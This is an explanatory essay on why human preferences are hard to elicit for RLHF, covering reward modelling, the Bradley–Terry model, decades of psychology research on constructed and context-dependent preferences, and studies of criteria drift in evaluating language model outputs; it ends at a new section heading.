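# Why human preferences are hard to elicit for training language models

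## How preference data is collected and what it assumes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people, called annotators, two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the recorded choices, called preference data, to learn a reward, then train the language model to write answers that score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, released in 2022, and other companies adopted the method around the same time. The method assumes that people hold preferences about answers and that asking brings those preferences out. Psychologists and survey researchers have long doubted this, because people can give answers without holding any opinion, or make up their minds on the spot from whatever cues are at hand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace these doubts back sixty years in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contains real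 preferences.

Developers turned to people's choices because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. In February 2025, Lambert asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem used regular rhyming couplets to describe a fish that finds endless wonders in its bowl. The other rhymed more loosely and played on the old joke that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so every lap feels new. A reader can pick one in under a minute, but it is harder to write a rule that would make the same choice. A programmer who wanted to reward good goldfish poems would have to decide in advance how much strict rhyme should count and whether the memory joke is charming or stale, then make similar decisions for every other request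 a user might make. By contrast, a question such as who is president has a right answer that a program can look for.

The poems also hint at the trouble. Few people have a view on memory jokes in goldfish poems until they meet one.

### From a choice to a trained model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. It starts with a model that was first trained to predict text from the web, and then trained to answer questions instead of continuing them, using roughly 10,000 worked examples.

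The developers take a prompt and have the model they are training write two or more responses. They could use responses from other models, but models write differently, and Lambert reports that preference data works better when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one.

Annotators then compare the responses. In an early Anthropic project, they used an eight-point scale that ran from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. The scale had no midpoint, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to favor one. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, has offered a "tie" button. ChatGPT has sometimes shown ordinary users two answers side by side and asked them to pick one, and many products have only a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Before training, Anthropic's researchers, like others, reduced the eight-point ratings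 to a record of which response won. A win shows only that the annotator judged one response better than the other, and both may have been wrong.

Next the developers train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which one people would choose. They usually take the language model they already have, add a small component that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts. Once trained, a reward model can score text that no person has read.

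In the last step the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and if developers push this too far they get text that scores well and reads badly. So they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

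average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. The developers choose β. A large value keeps the model close to where it began, while a small one lets it change more to increase reward. Annotators take no part in this step. The reward model instead extends the choices they made earlier, on a limited set of pairs, to everything else.

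### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. It holds that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their two scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

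P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the first goldfish poem scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 is about 1.22. Dividing 3.32 by their sum, 4.54, gives 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person chooses the first poem. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

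Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss,

loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

and adjust the reward model to bring the average loss down. With the scores above, an annotator who chooses the first poem adds a loss of 0.31, and one who chooses the second adds 1.31. The unexpected choice also pulls harder on the scores, by a factor of 0.73 to 0.27. If 100 annotators compare these two poems and 73 choose the first, the loss is smallest when the gap is about 1.0, which is where the example started. The gap between two scores is, in effect, a record of how often people chose one response over the other.

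There are many ways that 73 out of 100 people could choose the first poem. Perhaps 73 firmly prefer it and 27 firmly prefer the second. Perhaps all 100 lean slightly towards the first and would pick it about three times in four. Or perhaps 46 like the first poem and the other 54 have no opinion and guess, which adds 27 votes to each side. The fitted gap is the same in every case, but a developer who knew which case was true would want to respond differently to each.

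### Three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a developer who reads such a score as a measure of what people want must assume that each person has a preference about the response, that the annotation task captures that preference, and that pooling answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

They think these assumptions hold reasonably well where one response is plainly better than the other. Annotators then probably share an idea of what they are judging and hold a steady view of it, which the task records without much distortion. Disagreement is mostly random error, which averaging removes. Many RLHF tasks are plausibly like this. The assumptions are more doubtful for judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support or controversial advice, where annotators may have no settled view and may not even be answering the same question. One annotator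 may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third actionable. Even if each is perfectly consistent, the pooled score will mix three different things.

Other researchers had already criticized the assumption that people's answers can be pooled, because disagreement can reflect real differences in values that an average hides. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but think researchers should first ask whether the answers are preferences at all, since any debate over how to combine preferences presupposes that they are. That seems logically right, but how much it matters in practice depends on how many answers aren't preferences, which only evidence can settle.

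The argument for using a single score goes back to 1947, when von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one number per option is enough to represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must never run in a circle. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert judges that essentially none of the conditions holds for RLHF.

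A single click can hide quite different states of mind. Imagine four people who all choose the second goldfish poem.

- Ana does not care about goldfish poems and clicks because the task requires a click. Her answer is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter.
- Ben had never thought about it, meets the memory joke and finds that he likes it. He has a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question and options bring to mind.
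- Chloe would take this poem for herself and the rhyming one for a child's birthday card. She has a preference, but it varies with an occasion that the task never mentions.
- Dev has always liked this sort of poem and could not say why.

RLHF suits Dev very well because he can choose without explaining why. In the data, he looks exactly like the other three. Ben's case is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defend training on it. They object that the usual statistics cannot distinguish this person from someone who is guessing or reacting to the order of the options.

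### What people say and what they choose

Researchers learn what people want mainly from their stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a description. A revealed preference is what a person's choices or ratings of actual options imply they want. RLHF relies on revealed preferences, while a user who tells a chatbot to keep its answers short is giving a stated one. People can form either kind in the process of expressing it. Someone asked to describe the ideal goldfish poem may invent the description as they go, just as Ben worked out his choice when he saw the options.

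*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people say they want from a model and how the same people rate its responses, and several studies draw on it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries at the end of 2023. In a survey, participants first described in their own words how an AI model should behave, and marked on a slider how far they agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations with models: two about anything at all, two about something that touched on their values, and two about something on which people around them would disagree. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The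 software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn. Afterwards, participants rated the reasons for their choice using the same attributes as in the survey, which lets researchers compare what each person asked for with what that person favoured in practice. The dataset holds 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Its sample leans white, Western and educated. Participants got no guidelines on what a good answer looks like because the researchers wanted people's own opinions. The researchers call the ratings "contextual" rather than "revealed" preferences because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions that justify inferring preferences from choices.

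### Where people's choices still enter training

In early 2023, post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass through web text, meant almost entirely RLHF. Since then, much effort has moved to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage of post-training. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often specific to one prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and an AI judge would mark the response against the list. AI judges can also compare responses without a rubric. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison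 less than a cent.

People are now needed largely to judge qualities that nobody knows how to check, such as tone, clarity and warmth. DeepSeek R1, best known for its training on checkable problems, still went through a last stage that mixed those problems with rewards from preference-based reward models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained its reward model on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference data, along with votes from Arena and some synthetic safety data. It replaced the Bradley–Terry design with a generative reward model, on the evidence that such models generalise better. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative reward model that, during RLHF, reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. The developers still count a ranking as correct when it matches the one in the preference data, so the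 new design makes the same assumptions about the people who supplied that data.

By October 2026, NVIDIA was training a set of specialist models and then distilling them into one (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Lightning, the smaller of the report's two models, went through a lighter process of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Anthropic discloses less. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used to train Claude Opus 5, but this entry does not separate people's choices from those of AI judges.

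Smaller teams often collect no new judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ran its RLHF stage against an open reward model that others had built, and took only the prompts, not the labels, from a public preference dataset. Any human judgement in the result came from whatever data the reward model's builders had used.

The leading companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI judges. Lambert says they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects AI feedback will never replace it entirely. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets, which suggests that human data is not always low in bias. People's choices also have commercial value outside training. By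 Lambert's account, Arena, which sells model comparisons to companies, had annualized revenue of about $100 million at one point in 2026.

Some written rubrics are also based on choices between options. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), designed for models that generate images as well as text, starts from pairs in which a person has already chosen one option. A model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair, and a verifier checks whether each rubric supports the original choice. If the person had no opinion, the procedure can still produce a reason for the choice, and that reason is then treated as a criterion.

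## Laboratory studies of how people form preferences

A developer cannot tell from a single click which of the four people who picked the goldfish poem already had a preference. Asking again in a different way might help. Someone with a settled preference should favor the same thing whether they choose between two options or put a price on each, whether they see the options together or apart, and whether or not a third is available. Psychologists began testing this in the late 1960s, mostly with gambles, household goods and political questions. They found many context effects, in which people's choice of an option changes because of the other options, the wording or the situation, even though the option itself stays the same. The experimenters could often predict which way people would switch.

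### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet, likely to pay a modest amount, and a long shot that paid much more but usually lost. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same:

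safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen a safe bet.

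Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain these results by working out what would happen if each student had one true favorite and sometimes slipped when choosing or pricing. Even the best-fitting version of this model predicts that students would choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher as often as they did the opposite. They did so 3% of the time, but chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher 43% of the time. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets. They had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and they were as sure of the choices they later contradicted as of the ones they stuck to.

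Lichtenstein and Slovic think people do different calculations when they price a bet and when they choose between bets. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward to allow for the odds. Long shots need a large adjustment and safe bets only a small one, but people stop too early: the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their average value and long shots $3.56 above it. A choice has no obvious starting point, so people can compare odds with odds and prize with prize. Another group named buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices. They reversed less often, though 46 of the 66 students still made the expected reversal at a higher rate than its opposite.

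In a last experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered each question three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed 11 students and pressed them to resolve the contradiction. If gentler arguments failed, he showed how someone could use it to take their money. That person could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buy that back for less, and start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after this demonstration, and two refused. One student said that the long shot's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

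Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. He was not guessing, since his answers to each question consistently favored the same bet. Anyone who had repeated only one of the questions would have concluded that he had a firm preference, for the safe bet if they had asked him to choose and for the long shot if they had asked him to price the bets.

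Preference reversals have persisted in later studies. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. According to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove the effect, but reported in 1979 that it persisted.

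Loomes and Pogrebna also found a way to largely eliminate preference reversals. Because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers had them choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money. The sum at which a person chose the bet about half the time served as that person's inferred price for it. These inferred prices mostly agreed with people's choices between bets, and the few remaining reversals were small. But when the same people stated their prices directly, the usual pattern came back strongly. Their choices were reasonably consistent with one another, and their stated prices were also quite regular, but the two did not match. This is mildly encouraging for RLHF, which collects mostly choices, though the study concerned simple gambles with stated odds.

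When people's choices between gambles disagree with the prices they put on them, researchers have no way to check which is right. Besedes and Sarangi (2018) used sets of sixteen options that had an objective ranking, so they could identify mistakes. People did best when they chose, worse when they rated how happy each option would make them, and worst when they named a hypothetical price. They also did better when they saw the options together than one at a time.

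### Two programmers

Seeing options together can also change which one people favor. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could use a computer language called KY. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university, which graded on a five-point scale. One had a grade average of 4.9 and had written 10 programs in KY in the last two years. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. (Retellings often give the grades as 3.8 and 3.1, which come from a later version of the experiment.) Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. All of them said what salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

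| | Grades 4.9, 10 programs | Grades 3.0, 70 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Each student sees one candidate | $32,700 | $26,800 |
| Each student sees both | $31,200 | $33,200 |

The candidate with better grades is worth $5,900 more when students see the two separately, and $2,000 less when they see them together.

A student who sees only the candidate with 70 programs can't easily tell whether 70 is a lot, because KY does not exist and nobody knows how many programs a typical applicant has written in it. But a student at the university knows that a 3.0 grade average is unimpressive. Hsee checked this by asking students to rate how clearly they understood each number, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. So a student who sees this candidate alone has to rely mostly on the grades, and offers a low salary.

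When the student sees the two candidates side by side, 70 is seven times what the other candidate has managed, and 10 looks low. The comparison gives the student a standard for judging these numbers that was missing before. It helps much less with grades, because the student already had a standard for those. The experienced candidate gains $6,400 from the comparison, and the other loses $1,500.

Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that features that are hard to judge alone count for more when people can compare options. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee and colleagues describe, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other gave each side $500. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, since it paid them $100 more. When they rated the settlements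 one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher score. An equal split is easy to recognize as fair, but it is hard to judge whether $600 is a good result without another amount to compare it with.

I don't think a developer should assume that the side-by-side answer is better just because people have more information when they give it. In the neighbors' case, whoever accepts a settlement has to live with that one alone, and the unfairness may then bother them more than the missing $100.

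If the hypothesis is right, giving people a standard in some other way should also remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players and 202 students. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Lower distortion means better sound, but few students knew what a good figure was. They offered more for the 20-disc player when they saw the players separately and more for the 5-disc player when they saw both. Hsee told another group that most players on the market had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. The reversal disappeared in this group, which offered more for the 5-disc player either way.

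People's judgments also depend on how much they know beforehand. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants who score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. An evaluator who sees only one applicant and knows nothing about the test will have roughly the same impression of either. If the evaluator knows that the average is 600, 610 will seem good and 590 bad. If the evaluator knows the best and worst possible scores, the difference between the applicants will seem larger when the range is 550 to 650 than when it is 400 to 800.

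In the well-known programmer experiment, students clearly preferred good grades when they saw one candidate, but their preference for experience when they saw both was not clear. A difference that large would turn up about one time in ten even if they valued the candidates equally. The experiment does firmly establish that the advantage of good grades disappeared when students saw both candidates. In Hsee's study of second-hand music dictionaries, students clearly offered more for a dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for a like-new one with 10,000 when they saw both, but their preference for the like-new one when they saw them separately was only marginal.

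Later replications mostly support the original findings. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A team repeated this and two similar studies with 403 participants and described the result as "mostly successful" in the title of *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). The groups who saw only one option differed by 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 standard deviations in the original studies, and by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 in the replication, according to a conference abstract about it, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). The team found weaker support for the seemingly obvious result that people who see both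 options prefer the one with more.

### A third option

Many theories of choice assume that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of choosing between the first two. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people are equally likely to choose tea or coffee, offering juice may draw people away from both, but those who still choose a hot drink should split evenly.

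In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported a simple violation of the assumption that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others. They asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras, at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. Another group could also choose a camera at about $470, and 21% took it, while 57% took the middle camera and 22% the cheapest. If the assumption held, the two original cameras would have kept about 40% each, but the odds between them went from even to 2.6 to 1 in favor of the middle one. Researchers call this the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when another one makes it the middle choice.

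The attraction effect occurs when adding a worse third option, often called a decoy, makes people more likely to choose a similar but better one. Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but 46% now chose the elegant one. The decoy was clearly worse than the elegant pen but not so clearly worse than the cash, so it made the elegant pen look good. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported the effect in 1982, and dozens of studies followed.

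Most of those studies described products with numbers, and Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the effect depended on this. They found it with a toaster oven that scored 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. They typically did not find it when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when hotel rooms had a price in dollars but a photograph in place of a quality score. They argue that tastes and pictures do not support the comparisons that drive the effect, and they doubt that it matters much outside the laboratory. Working separately, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect, mostly with pictures and verbal descriptions, and reported succeeding 11 times.

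Huber and his original colleagues replied that the effect was never supposed to appear everywhere. For instance, people have to notice that the decoy is worse and must not already strongly prefer one of the main options. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it considerably limits where the theory applies, since people outside the laboratory often have strong preferences and often overlook decoys.

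The attraction effect may not depend on numbers either. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguish visual features that people see as amounts, such as a bottle's volume, from those with no natural scale, such as its color. They found the effect with pictures when the features were amounts. In 2025, *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* went further and called the contrast between numbers and perception superficial. The study found the effect with options that mixed numerical and perceptual features, and sometimes failed to find it with numbers alone. It argued that the effect depends on how the features relate to each other.

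A chatbot's answer does not come with scores for warmth and clarity, and reading one is more like tasting a drink than reading a specification sheet. So although adding a bad third toaster oven pushes people towards the one it resembles, only experiments with annotators can show whether a bad third answer has the same effect.

### Missing opinions and invented reasons

In all these experiments, people at least had options that really differed. Survey researchers had a more basic worry, that people might answer questions without having an opinion. Interviewers from the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview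 to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

People could simply have changed their minds. But if opinions drift, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart, and on the power and housing question they agreed about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and the rest were answering more or less at random. Suppose a share *s* of people always give the same answer and everyone else flips a coin. Then the rate of agreement is

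s + (1 − s) / 2

and setting this to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. On these figures, seven people in ten would have non-attitudes.

Other researchers think this is too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which a person with a steady opinion might reasonably answer either way. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind. Someone who distrusts big government but remembers a relative who lived in public housing may change answers as often as someone answering at random, even though each answer reflects a real consideration. We can't tell which account is right from the rate of agreement alone, and the same problem arises when annotators judge the same pair of responses twice.

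People can give reasons for a choice even when they had no basis for it. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and gave their reasons. They chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly if position might have influenced them, nearly all said no.

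In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to replace the chosen face with the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately and, even by a generous count, no more than about a quarter overall. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes citing features that the originally chosen face did not have, such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". They later found it among supermarket customers who tasted jams and smelled teas, so unlike the attraction effect, it does not seem to require stylized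 descriptions. Other researchers have since tested for it in annotators of AI text.

Participants who accepted a swapped photograph may still have had a preference. They may have liked one face slightly more, forgotten which, and trusted the photograph in front of them. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but had an interviewer help some participants describe how they had made their choice before they saw the photograph again. These participants caught 80% of the swaps. So they retained traces of their original choice, which most people do not consult unless prompted. But Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. The explanations they had made up seem to have changed their preferences.

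Both experiments give anyone collecting preferences more cause to doubt the reasons people state than the choices they make. A person like Dev, who has always liked a certain kind of poem and cannot say why, could give a fluent explanation if asked, but it might have little to do with the poem.

### Three explanations

Researchers broadly agree that people's answers depend on context, but disagree about what this reveals. In an influential 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people construct most preferences rather than recalling values they already hold, and that they use different methods for different tasks.

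Plott disagreed. After he and Grether tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, he proposed in 1996 that people do have consistent preferences but need to discover them. In his account, people's first answers are impulsive, and they learn what they want through practice, feedback and having something at stake. Simonson, who had himself documented many context effects, made a related argument in 2008. He proposed that people have "inherent preferences", dispositions to like some things and not others, which may lie dormant until they experience the thing itself. Someone may not know whether they would like a "medium" pillow, and so be easily swayed by how a shop describes it, but after sleeping on it for a few nights they will know whether it is comfortable.

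A third group thinks many supposed inconsistencies are just people learning. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, accept that people construct preferences but deny that this makes them irrational. People can learn about the wider world from the options they are offered. If a shopper knows nothing about cameras except that they want an ordinary one, and the cameras on the shelf cost from $170 to $470, one in the middle of that range is a sensible guess. If the shelf had a different range, the same shopper with the same tastes should guess differently.

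These accounts differ on what should make a context effect disappear. If people are learning from the menu, telling them in advance what they would learn from it should be enough. If they are discovering their preferences, they need experience. If they build each answer to fit the task, neither information nor experience will help for long while the tasks differ.

The programmer experiment is the best evidence that people learn from the options they are shown. Sher and McKenzie reran it in 2014 with grades of 3.8 and 3.1 and a made-up language called YT, and asked participants to estimate how many YT programs low, average and high applicants would have written. Participants who had seen only the candidate with 10 programs gave low estimates, while those who had seen only the one with 70 gave high estimates, which explains why 70 had not impressed them. Sher and McKenzie then gave each set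 of estimates to a new participant as background information. Each new participant saw only one candidate, but the salaries they offered showed the same reversal. Since this second group never compared two candidates, the beliefs that a comparison produces must be enough to cause the effect. Participants' preferences did not have to change, because they all wanted an experienced programmer and differed only over how many programs counted as experienced.

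McKenzie and colleagues draw a general test from this. They argue that requiring people to give the same answer in every context is too strict. Researchers should instead measure how the context changes people's beliefs and how those beliefs change their preferences, and then check whether the two together account for the change in choice. Drazen Prelec and colleagues had run a similar test in 1997. They asked people how their tastes compared with other consumers' and, after showing them two or three products, how good each product was relative to the market. From these answers they calculated how much a third product ought to sway a reasonable person, and a week later they had people choose. Reasonable inference accounted for most, but not all, of the attraction and compromise effects.

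The same idea led to a stranger prediction. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) made up three sound systems with three meaningless features:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B, and has no other idea of what is normal, will infer that A is good on two features and B on one, and so prefer A. By the same reasoning, they will prefer B to C and C to A. Each choice is sensible given what the person can see, even though circular choices like these are a textbook sign of irrationality. A third of participants chose this way reliably enough for the pattern to show up in their individual data. I find this less decisive than the yoked experiment with the programmers, because a person who just counted which system won on more features, and inferred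 nothing about the market, would make the same circular choices.

Learning from the menu explains results with gambles less well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students knew every prize and probability, so they had no market to make inferences about, but they still reversed their preferences. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) partly defend the explanation for the effects of adding a third option. They show that if people can calculate an option's value only roughly, comparing it with others gives them extra evidence about whether their estimate is right, and someone who makes the best use of this evidence will sometimes switch when an option is added. But that does not explain why people who state prices err so consistently in favor of long shots. Slovic's account, in which people construct prices and choices by different methods, fits this pattern best.

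Random numbers make a cleaner test because nobody can reasonably learn anything from them. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers and say whether they would pay that many dollars for items such as wine and a keyboard. Students with higher digits then offered more, though nearly all students still offered more for the better of two wines. In a related experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise, and an arbitrary starting figure still affected their answers after they had heard the noise several times. If the effect were robust, it would count against both the idea that people discover preferences they already have and the idea that they learn from the options they are shown. But Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a much smaller effect when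 they repeated the noise experiment in 2014.

There is also direct evidence that experience helps. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, studied people's tendency to spread money or choices evenly over the categories they are shown. For example, someone dividing a donation between "local charities" and "international charities" may give half to each, but give local ones far less if the form lists four kinds of international charity separately. The tendency was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger or more accessible preferences. List (2003) found that novice collectors of sports memorabilia were reluctant to swap an item they had just received for one of similar value, while experienced traders were not. However, the casino patrons in Las Vegas had plenty of experience with gambling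 and still reversed their preferences. Plott could reply that this experience was not relevant, since they had rarely had to name a price for a bet.

Experience can help people discover their preferences only if those preferences already exist, and steadier answers after practice don't prove that they do, since people may just be settling into a habit. A better test would push two groups towards different options by changing the options offered or the wording of the question, then let everyone live with both options for a while and ask again. If people have inherent preferences, the groups should converge, while individuals should differ according to their own tastes. If people construct preferences each time, their answers should still depend on what they first chose or how the last question was worded. Few of the classic experiments ran long enough to find out, since most were over in an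 hour and involved things that participants never took home.

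## Observing users work out what they want from a model

Many people now have to decide whether a language model's answer is good enough. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have watched people do this and asked them to explain their standards as they went. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people's standards changed as they read the model's answers, and called this criteria drift.

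### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who built products with language models and showed them GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs for 100 tweets. The model's instructions were to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for telling good outputs from bad ones, using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs good or bad, and then looks for checks that agree with those marks.

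Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted old ones. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Perhaps they realized that their rule had been too strict, or they relaxed it to suit what the model could do. Another participant had not considered whether the model should list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

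People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Some who had started with criteria regretted it, and one said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The two participants who started with grades found it useful, but still refined their criteria as they graded more. Some people went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so that person's standards would look steadier in the recorded data than they were.

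Some apparent drift may come from wording. All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should not list Nike at all if it appeared only as "#Nike", while another just wanted the "#" removed. Both got the same check, which looked for the "#" character. The participant who wanted Nike left out clarified the rule only after grading several outputs. That participant may have held this view all along and worded it badly, or may have formed it after seeing "#Nike".

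Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled people's criteria, since new outputs can always raise new questions, much as new cases do for a court. They conclude that it is impossible to fix criteria completely before people judge outputs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent less than an hour on a task that was mostly chosen for them. They might have been vague about what they wanted because they would never use the output, a list of names in tweets.

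### What experts know in advance

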